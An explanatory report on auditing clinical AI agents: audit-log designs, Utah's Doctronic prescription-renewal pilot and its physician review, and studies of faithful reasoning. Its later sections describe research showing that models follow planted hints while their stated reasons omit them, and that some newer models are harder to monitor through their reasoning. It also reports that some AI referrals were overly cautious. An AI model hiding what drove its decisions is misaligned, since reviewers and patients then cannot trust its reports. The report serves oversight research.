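ClinGuard allows only low-risk administrative actions without approval. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them, so a lisinopril renewal would probably need a signature. The second check would still not have found the cough, because the claim that the patient tolerates the drug cites a real source, the signed note.

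To test the ClinGuard checker, Wu and colleagues took 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records with identities removed. They made five faulty versions of each: one lacked a required document, one cited an invented policy, one skipped a condition, one used out-of-date patient data and one reported a half-finished action as complete. An interception counted only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of the 1,000 faulty synthetic proposals and 87.4% of the 500 based on real records. For the synthetic patients, its rate was 99% to 100% for four of the faults but only 56.5% for missing documents, because every original already lacked required paperwork.

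These figures show that the checks work as designed. The researchers derived the faults from the checks, not from incidents in hospitals, and they acknowledge that someone else needs to devise an independent set. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked the necessary forms, so the tests did not show that ClinGuard lets a sound action through. Three of the researchers are inventors on a pending patent application covering the system.

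### The January 2026 framework: who approved the agent

A log of one renewal shows that protocol version 4 required no approval, but it doesn't show who adopted that protocol or why. Ojewale and colleagues' framework, published in January 2026, addresses this by recording an AI system's history from model selection through testing, release and later changes. It keeps human decisions in the same chain as technical events. An "approval" entry, for example, includes the person responsible, the reasons, any conditions and links to supporting documents.

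The researchers illustrate the framework with an invented case. A health system introduces NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care. Months later, its safety office notices a group of patients whose follow-up after abnormal tests was late, and finds that many of their doctors had used NoteAssist. Investigators need to know which version and instructions were in use at each visit, how they had changed, and how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unedited. They also need to know who approved expanding its use beyond a small group of early users. At present, this information may be scattered across vendor documents, EHR settings and emails. With the framework, investigators could put the changes and the late follow-ups on one timeline. That might show that the problem began after a template change, but as Ojewale and colleagues recognise, it would not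 prove that the template caused the problem.

NoteAssist is a hypothetical scenario. The researchers have released working code that records events from training and live use and lets managers enter approvals, but they call it a proof of concept and have not evaluated it in a hospital. For live requests, the code stores hashes of the input and reply, with an optional short preview. This protects privacy, but a reviewer must get the original text from somewhere else and can then use the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

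### EHR2Trace: what was available at the time

An agent's log should also show when each piece of data became available. Suppose a laboratory takes the lisinopril patient's blood at 9:00 and reports a dangerously high potassium level at 17:00. The chart may list the result under 9:00, so a reviewer could wrongly blame the agent for ignoring it at 16:02.

EHR2Trace keeps these two times apart. It converts existing patient records into a common form for training and testing models, and links each event to the row it came from, but it does not log what agents do. It also distinguishes ordering a drug, dispensing it and giving it to the patient, so a renewal that the patient never collected does not look like treatment. Yang and colleagues converted records from three US sources into 846.4 million events and planted 28 faults. The system's 55 checks detected all of them, but the 34 checks that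 do not compare data between stages or against reference information detected only 13. As with ClinGuard, the researchers chose the faults themselves, and they name errors collected independently as a next step.

Their prediction experiment shows how much the recorded times matter. They trained models to predict which of 131,007 hospital patients would die by the day after discharge, using information from up to six hours after admission. With correctly dated records, the model reached an AUC of 0.829. When the researchers backdated all diagnoses from the stay to the moment of admission, the AUC rose to 0.965 because the model had access to diagnoses that doctors had not yet made. That model's AUC fell to 0.642 when it was tested on correctly dated records. An agent tested on backdated records could also score well and then do badly in a clinic.

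EHR2Trace relies on the times that hospitals recorded. Where a record gave no availability time, EHR2Trace treated the data as available from the time of the event and flagged this as an assumption. It did this for 11.3% of timed events in one source, 51.0% in another and 99.8% in the third. It also does not track when someone revised an individual field. An agent avoids both problems if it logs its own search results as they arrive.

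### What remains untested, and what a full log costs

None of the three designs has evidence from live care. Duke plans a trial in which hospital units will switch from usual care to ClinGuard in random order. ClinGuard will at first only observe, and later a person will have to approve every action that affects anyone outside the hospital. The main outcomes are how long patients wait for a nursing facility and how often staff have to redo work. Neither measures whether a reviewer could use the log to explain a harm. Testing that would mean giving reviewers the logs of cases with known failures and measuring how often they find the cause. For the lisinopril renewal, they would need to notice that the agent had not made a particular search.

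Checks and logging seem to add little computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding an entry to the chain took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and verifying 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. All of ClinGuard's checks and logging took less than 1% of the total time for each proposal, and most of the total was spent waiting for the language model. These results come from a single workstation, so a busy hospital could see delays.

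Storage should also be affordable for simple tasks. If each lisinopril-style renewal needed 200 kilobytes for the data, the model's input and its reply, 20,000 renewals a year would take up 4 gigabytes. An agent that reads whole charts and makes dozens of calls would need far more. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that people will need software to search and summarise millions of entries.

A clinic also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. ClinGuard authorises no action if it cannot write a log entry, which prevents untraceable actions but could leave a patient without her tablets. The clinic would need staff who can take over the renewals.

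The harder problem with a full log is privacy, because it copies parts of the patient's chart into another system, possibly one that the agent's vendor runs. If the patient later has a mistake in her chart corrected, the old text has to stay in the log because it is what the agent saw. Deleting an entry would also break the chain. Developers can avoid this by storing the patient data separately and putting only its hash in the chain, so that the clinic can later delete the data without affecting the other entries. The hash should include a secret random value, because otherwise someone could work out a blood-pressure reading by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

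Once the clinic deletes the data, however, a reviewer can no longer check what information the agent had. HL7 describes its fullest level of recording as very verbose and suggests it may not be justified beyond a model's initial use. But an agent may have been in use for years when it renews the wrong drug, and the harm may take months more to appear, so a reviewer could have few records to examine. A clinic that cannot keep everything could keep full logs for actions that no clinician approved and shorter ones for drafts that a person checked.

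## Utah's prescription renewal pilot, 2026

In December 2025 an AI system in Utah began processing prescription renewals for real patients. It belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free online AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. The system interviews the patient and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. In later stages of the pilot, it may send the prescription to the pharmacy before a doctor reviews it. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026. So far, the pilot has shown more about what a state and a company are willing to record than about how an autonomous system performs.

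State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the waiver. It can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time to find out whether the rule should change. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. The agreement incorporates Doctronic's proposal and requires the company to follow it, so the promises in the proposal are binding.

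### From the identity check to the pharmacy

Suppose the lisinopril patient runs out of tablets in May and tries to renew her prescription through Doctronic instead of her clinic. Lisinopril is number 114 on the agreement's list of 192 drugs, which contains no controlled substances.

Before the interview starts, the website must tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. Then she photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug, dose and name and checks that the name is hers. It also searches Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between US prescribers and pharmacies, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over the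 case.

The AI system then covers eight topics: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, how well it is working, new side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including whether laboratory tests are up to date), allergies, and symptoms related to the drug or the condition. This gives the patient a chance to mention her cough, which she would not get from an agent that only reads her chart. But the proposal does not specify how the questions are worded. She told her doctor that the tablets were fine, and she would probably answer a general question the same way here, but she would say yes if asked "Have you had a dry cough?"

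Her other medicines might also reveal the cough. Benzonatate, a cough suppressant, is on the same list of 192 drugs. If another doctor had prescribed it for her, the system would have a reason to ask why she needed it.

If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a problem with the drug, it must refer the case to a physician. It cannot change a dose or start a new drug, so it could not switch her to losartan, a common substitute for patients who cough on lisinopril, even though losartan is on the list of drugs it can renew. It should therefore refer her to a physician. She can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

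### The three phases of physician review

| Phase | Renewals that physicians review | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients for all drugs together and requires a review of every renewal in phase two. Two press reports differ from it. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample.

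The state has since changed the threshold to something close to Becker's version. Each medication group can now move to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. The agreement lists measures the office should consider, such as how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

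If physicians find no faulty renewals among 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to audits of notes. A clean result in 1,000 patients would lower the limit to 0.3%. The limit for a single drug is much higher. If 10 of the first 250 patients took lisinopril and physicians found nothing wrong with their renewals, the error rate for lisinopril could be as high as 26%.

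Counting by medication group is therefore an improvement. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, such as cardiovascular drugs, Doctronic would need at least 2,250 prescriptions to take every group through phase one. But 250 cardiovascular renewals might include only a few for lisinopril.

Phase three could miss problems for a long time, because reviewers check only a sample of renewals and may not recognise a fault when they see one. If three renewals were faulty each month, a 5% sample would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them in a given month (1 − 0.95³), and a 10% sample would have a 27% chance. On average, the first faulty renewal to appear in a 5% sample would be the 20th, nearly seven months after the problem began. In a 10% sample it would be the 10th, after a little over three months.

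Doctronic also plans to have a second language model check every conversation. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, such checkers detected false statements in clinical notes far more reliably than omissions. A similar checker might detect a wrong dose but fail to detect that the system left out a question it should have asked.

### What the company must record

In a single sentence of its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". The sentence does not define a decision point or specify how long the company keeps the log, who may read it, or whether each entry includes the software version. Doctronic might log the whole interview and every reply from Surescripts, or only a list of the checks each patient passed.

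The interview would be the most useful part of a complete log. Patients text with the AI system, so the log would show exactly what it asked about side effects and what the patient answered, without the transcription errors that affect AI scribes. After the fall, a reviewer could find out in minutes whether anyone had asked about a cough.

To protect privacy, Doctronic promises to store no patient data beyond what is "clinically necessary for continuity of care and quality assurance purposes". The company could reasonably conclude that it no longer needs the log of a patient's interview once the 90-day supply has run out, so the log might be gone before the patient is injured.

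The software version matters because Doctronic expects to change the system during the pilot. The proposal describes regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and training that incorporates clinical outcomes. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Changes to the proposal need the office's written approval, but updates may not need separate approval because the proposal already provides for them. Clean results from before an update would be weak evidence about the system that patients use after it.

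The patient has a weaker claim to a record than she would have with a human telehealth provider. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to create and keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Section 16(A)(3) of the agreement releases the AI system from that duty, without giving a reason. Other laws still apply, so HIPAA might entitle her to see records the company holds about her, but that would not help if the company had kept nothing about the interview.

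Her own doctor may not know about the renewal either. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the refill data go to Surescripts, but Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber. The clinic's chart could suggest that she stopped taking lisinopril when her supply ran out, and a specialist relying on the chart would have no reason to suspect the drug.

A reviewer would most likely start at the pharmacy, because Doctronic must clearly identify each renewal to the pharmacist as coming from an AI system. The agreement does not specify how Doctronic must label renewals, or require the pharmacy to keep the label. If the label were lost, the prescription would look as if a physician had written it.

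The state receives mostly summary information. Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints, along with excerpts from a random sample of cases with identifying details removed. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. These reports help the office audit the system as a whole, but the office would need the company's log to reconstruct one patient's renewal.

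### The physician named on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either individually or, in the words of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". From phase two onwards, the named physician may therefore not have seen the request when the prescription goes out.

Section 15(D) protects this physician from licensing discipline only if she relied on the AI system, did nothing more than serve as the named prescriber, and did not deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. A physician who individually approves a renewal in phase one does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the protection probably does not cover her.

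The office says on its FAQ page that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards themselves have not changed, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them against a physician who meets the two conditions.

This protection is reasonable, since it would be harsh to discipline a physician for a decision she had no part in, and few would let their names be used without some assurance. But the conditions also give her a reason to stay uninvolved. If a pharmacist calls about the patient's cough and the named physician takes the call, she may lose the protection because she has dealt with another healthcare provider. The agreement requires Doctronic to give pharmacists a way to reach a physician, so the company would do better to have someone else answer.

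The protection does not extend to lawsuits, because sections 4(D) and 6(B)(3) of the agreement preserve the legal remedies of anyone the system harms. The agreement also makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Yet Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to both clauses in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment. The office now states that its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

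### The first results

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those patients had new complaints, so the study did not measure how well the system handles renewals.

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet covering the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

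| AI system's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Refer to a physician | 19.3% | 8.7% | 28% |
| All cases | 84.8% | 15.2% | 100% |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. The 6.5% matters most for safety because in phases two and three those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before a physician objected, whereas an unnecessary referral mainly takes up the patient's time.

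The state's sheet also gives a figure of 97%, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) correctly describes as the share of recommended renewals with which at least one of two physicians agreed. The second physician read only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only increase the agreement rate. The second physician agreed with the AI system in about two-thirds of those cases, which raised the rate from 91% to 97%. If two physicians had read every case, they could not have both approved more than 91%.

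All the reviewers were Doctronic physicians. The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. With 200 cases, for example, the 91% would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI system as often as they agree with one another. The second reviews covered only the disputed cases, so they cannot establish this. A fair comparison would need two physicians to judge a random sample independently.

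Even a perfect agreement rate would not show that the AI system had asked the right questions, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. If it never asked the lisinopril patient about a cough, the physician would see a well-controlled patient with no side effects and would probably agree. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. A better test would have a clinician interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI system's questions, then compare the findings.

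According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public by about three months after the launch. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

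The lack of reported incidents is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of safety. A patient who faints after months of coughing would go to a hospital, and she and the hospital staff might not think to tell Doctronic. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, though it had heard favourable accounts of round-the-clock access, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

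### The medical board's demand to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and continued benefit, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The case of the lisinopril patient closely matches this concern.

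The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. They wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that physicians were approving every renewal, so it was already operating safely at the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess later proposals. A joint working group followed.

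The officials had a good answer for phase one, provided the physicians had enough information. That answer does not apply to phases two and three, when the prescription goes out before any review. In their reply, the officials say the phase-two review happens "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

The board described how doctors should renew prescriptions, but they don't always do it that way. The office points out in its memorandum that a covering clinician often approves a queue of requests with little individual review. Doctronic's interview could be more thorough than such a review.

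A favourable outside assessment appeared in March, before the state released any agreement rates. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum* that Stanford Law School republished, credits the pilot with "meaningful safeguards", including physician review for the first 250 patients and automatic escalation. The state has an advisory group on healthcare AI, whose members include Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford.

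### Access to the patient's existing records

Doctronic's system can check what a pharmacy has dispensed but does not routinely have access to the patient's chart. Critics wanted the state to require that access, and the office addressed the question in its memorandum of 6 May 2026. It called the chart "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record". A chart may contain laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses, drug reactions and notes on why a doctor stopped a treatment.

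The office considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's chart or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would have to recommend one of these by the patient's second visit, and record the reason if she declined.
- **Option C:** Nothing would change.

The office recommended Option B. According to the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could shut out the people who most need another way to renew prescriptions. The office also argued that other prescribers often work without a full chart. For example, Utah pharmacists can use the pharmacy's own records to dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed.

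The memorandum concedes that these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. The pilot covers long-term treatment, where a patient's history matters most.

One of the office's main arguments is hard to reconcile with the drug list. The office states in its memorandum that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", and concludes that a full chart would add little safety for the listed drugs. But doctors routinely check kidney function and potassium in patients on the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, and thyroid function in patients on levothyroxine, and both drugs are on the list. The office itself recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug on the list. The interview covers laboratory tests, but a patient may not know when she last had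 one or what it showed.

Access to the chart might not have helped the lisinopril patient. The system could have relied on the signed note and missed her call in March, as the clinic's agent did. A chart can supply facts that a patient forgets, but its errors can also make her answers seem less important.

Specific questions might help more, and the memorandum proposes them for some riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system would ask about bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding, and any positive answer would send the case to a physician. Lisinopril is not on that list, but asking about cough in the same way would work and would add only one question.

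It is unclear how much of the memorandum took effect. The state's slides list better chart access and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements, but the office's list of contract changes includes only the new phase-two threshold and the removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines.

### After the first twelve months

The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the office's FAQ page mentions up to two. By late November 2026, neither the state nor Doctronic appeared to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but this referred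 to the state's response to the board's criticism.

The findings of the independent review do not appear to be public either. The office had started that review by May, and the results should show whether physicians with no ties to Doctronic reach the same agreement rates. If the agreement was not extended, Doctronic's final report was due within 30 days of the end date, by about 23 November. The report must cover any harm to users, legal action and complaints.

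On 5 October, Utah announced that it had approved three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system will diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels for it, so it can start a treatment as well as continue one. The law firm considers professional oversight and accountability important open questions in all three.

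Some of the state's later terms are stricter. On its FAQ page, the office describes a general model for pilots that diagnose and treat. Two independent physicians approve each prescription at first. Before moving past this stage, a company must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and have missed none of the conditions that should stop a prescription. It must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's pilot.

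According to HealthDay, physicians will review Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% based on the first group and 0.75% based on the second. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a weak basis for prescribing blood-pressure drugs.

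The office says independent auditors will also test the safeguards and examine decision logs, with identifying details removed, in the acne and physiotherapy pilots. It does not describe such audits for prescription renewals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the expanded programme will use third-party evaluators more broadly. If they also examined Doctronic's logs, they could select a few lisinopril renewals and check whether each log entry contains the questions, the answers and the software version.

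## Whether an AI system's reasons can be recovered afterwards

A reviewer who asks why an AI agent renewed a lisinopril prescription may want to know what happened, what reasons the system gave, or what caused its output. A full log records the first two but not the third. A language model produces text through billions of calculations, and the reasons it states are more text produced the same way. Researchers call stated reasons faithful to the extent that they match what actually produced the output. Some researchers study the calculations directly, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, found no clinical work that used this approach.

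In the May renewal, the agent never searched the message folder. Suppose it had, and the model's input had included both the receptionist's record of the cough and the signed note that the patient tolerates lisinopril well. Suppose also that the model had still proposed a renewal and written, "Blood pressure at target. Kidney function normal. Cough noted, probably dust." The reviewer would want to know whether the cough affected the decision and whether anything else did.

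### Running the same version again

An obvious first test is to rerun the same version of the system on the same input, as can be done with stored photographs from the autonomous eye test. A matching result would show that this version can produce a renewal from this input, but not why it did.

Many agents depend on a language model that another company hosts. If that company has changed or withdrawn the model by the time the patient falls, the clinic cannot replay the renewal, however good its log is.

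Outputs can also vary between runs of the same version. The software chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) set the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness. Their models still switched answers around 1% to 5% of the time because of remaining randomness or small differences in the prompt.

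At a higher temperature, the reasons vary much more than the answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ten times each. Depending on the model, an average of 73% to 96% of runs gave the same answer, but any two runs shared, on average, less than 15% of the clinical factors they cited. Some of that difference is probably different wording for the same idea. Even so, a reviewer who replays the renewal could get the same decision with a new set of reasons, and would have no way to tell which set was right.

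A replay also needs the patient's data as they stood in May. By the time of the review, the chart includes the fall and perhaps a specialist's finding that lisinopril caused the cough. A model reading that chart would probably refuse the renewal, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the agent had malfunctioned.

### Removing the cough

If the old version of the model still runs and the inputs are on file, the reviewer can also change one fact in the input and see whether the output changes. The same input can produce different outputs, so the reviewer needs to run each version of the input more than once. In this invented example, the reviewer runs the model 50 times on the original input and 50 times with the cough removed. The reviewer also suspects that the reassuring sentence in the signed note affected the output, and so repeats both sets of runs without that sentence.

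| Signed note | Renewals in 50 runs, cough in the input | Renewals in 50 runs, cough removed |
|---|---|---|
| Includes "tolerating lisinopril well" | 46 | 47 |
| Without that sentence | 19 | 44 |

In all the other runs, the model referred the patient to a doctor.

With the sentence in place, removing the cough changed the renewal rate by only two percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten, so the reviewer could rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Without the sentence, the cough reduced renewals from 44 to 19, far more than chance would explain. The model could respond to the cough, but the sentence largely cancelled its effect. The reviewer could conclude that, for this version and this input, the AI scribe's misleading sentence made the renewal much more likely, even though the model's written reasons had not mentioned it.

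The runs show only a tendency. They cannot establish what caused the one output in May, because the model still referred the patient in 4 of 50 runs with the original input. They also do not show how the model combined the two statements or whether the renewal was medically sound. Moreover, considering a fact properly may not change the result. A doctor who thought carefully about the cough and blamed it on dust would renew the drug, just as she would if the patient had no cough.

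The method also has practical weaknesses. Cutting a sentence can leave a gap that affects the model, so the reviewer should also remove something irrelevant, such as a mention of a flu vaccination, and check that the results stay the same. The reviewer also has to think of the right fact to remove. Someone who tested only the cough would have seen 46 and 47 and stopped there.

Bolla and colleagues used the same approach to test the reasons models state. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Across the types of concept they reported, the figure ranged from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomy. In one question about a newborn, a model cited facial abnormalities and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer,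 but removing the facial abnormalities did not.

The other 77% of cited concepts may still have influenced the answers. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so an answer can stay the same after the removal of a clue that the model used. This may help explain why removals changed the answer less often when it was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The researchers suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons later. Chance raises the figures, because some answers would have changed anyway. The less consistent a model's answers were across identical runs, the more often a removal changed them. Bolla and colleagues present their score as a measure of how outputs respond to changes, not as proof of what happens inside the model.

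A second model giving the same answer is also weak support for the first model's stated reason. Two of the six models chose the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited.

### Planted hints

Researchers can also look for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. They plant a hint in a question, then check whether the answer moves towards the hint and whether the reasoning mentions it.

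Chua and Evans tested whether models' written reasoning described what had influenced their answers, using multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test. They added hints to some questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and another model judged whether the written reasoning described the hint's influence. Repeating the hint did not count. DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning model" trained to work through problems in writing, described the influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. Two other reasoning models described it in 47% and 68% of cases.

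How often the three reasoning models described a hint's influence depended heavily on the type of hint. When a black square marked the suggested answer, they did so in only 17% to 35% of cases. When a user objected to their first answer and asked "Are you sure?", they almost never gave the objection as their reason for changing it.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, obtained lower figures in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions, using the same kinds of hint in 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another, including the next version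 of the same product. The measured rate also depends on how researchers classify the reasoning. Young notes that three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Reasoning models write a long working text before the visible answer. A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. This comparison is directly relevant to what a clinic should store.

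| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log that kept only the visible answer would have lost the evidence in more than half of these cases. However, Young searched for keywords, and common ones such as "source" and "pattern" are more likely to appear by chance in a working text of several thousand words than in a short answer, so the true gap may be smaller. A clinic can keep the working text only if the vendor supplies it.

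Some researchers dispute what these experiments measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on it. This is a fair criticism of counting mentions, but it helps the reviewer less, because accurate reasoning can still leave out the sentence that tipped the decision.

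OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the model before it, so newer models will not necessarily be easier to review.

### Tests with medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered 86% to 92% of the unaltered questions correctly. For each step of a model's reasoning, the researchers then blanked out the matching information in the question and asked again. About 10% of these changes altered the answer. As in the study by Bolla and colleagues, overlapping clues could partly explain this low figure.

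The same study's results with hints are harder to dismiss. When the researchers added "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and B was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers detected mentions automatically and could have missed subtle ones. In a clinical setting, a model might similarly follow a confident but mistaken line in a referral letter and give only medical reasons for its conclusion.

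*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of this kind, with 1,804 medical questions and seven types of hint. Some hints resemble things a model might find in a real chart, such as a user's suggestion, a questionable source or the model's own previous answer. None of the seven models tested combined accuracy, resistance to hints and open acknowledgement of them as well as the researchers wanted. The test's faithfulness score is awkward, though, because a model earns credit only by following a misleading hint and acknowledging it, so one that ignored every hint would score zero.

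Reasoning that sounds like a good clinician's is a weak guide to how an AI system reached its answer. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) examined 750 pieces of diagnostic reasoning by language models on published hospital cases. Among models that reached accurate diagnoses, the reasoning was not measurably more alike for clinically similar cases than for different ones.

A reviewer should therefore use written reasons mainly as leads. The reviewer learns very little if the agent's working text reads "side effects considered", but "messages not needed for a routine renewal" is something to investigate, whether or not that thought decided the outcome.

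### ClinTraj: rating the decisions instead

An auditor who cannot recover a system's reasons can still judge its decisions against the information it had. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a procedure for this called ClinTraj. It replays a past case as a series of checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day or stage with new findings. At each checkpoint, the AI system receives only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, without the clinicians' opinions. It then proposes tests, treatment and next steps, and at the last checkpoint it gives a final diagnosis.

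Raters score each decision for clinical validity and potential harm. They rate validity as acceptable, suboptimal but defensible, or unacceptable. They rate potential harm as none, mild, moderate or severe, based on what could happen if someone followed the advice, including its omissions. The two scores can differ, since an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but harmless. The worst element determines the score for the whole decision, and a decision with moderate or severe potential harm counts as potentially unsafe. Raters know the patient's final diagnosis but are instructed not to penalise a system for missing it before the evidence supported it.

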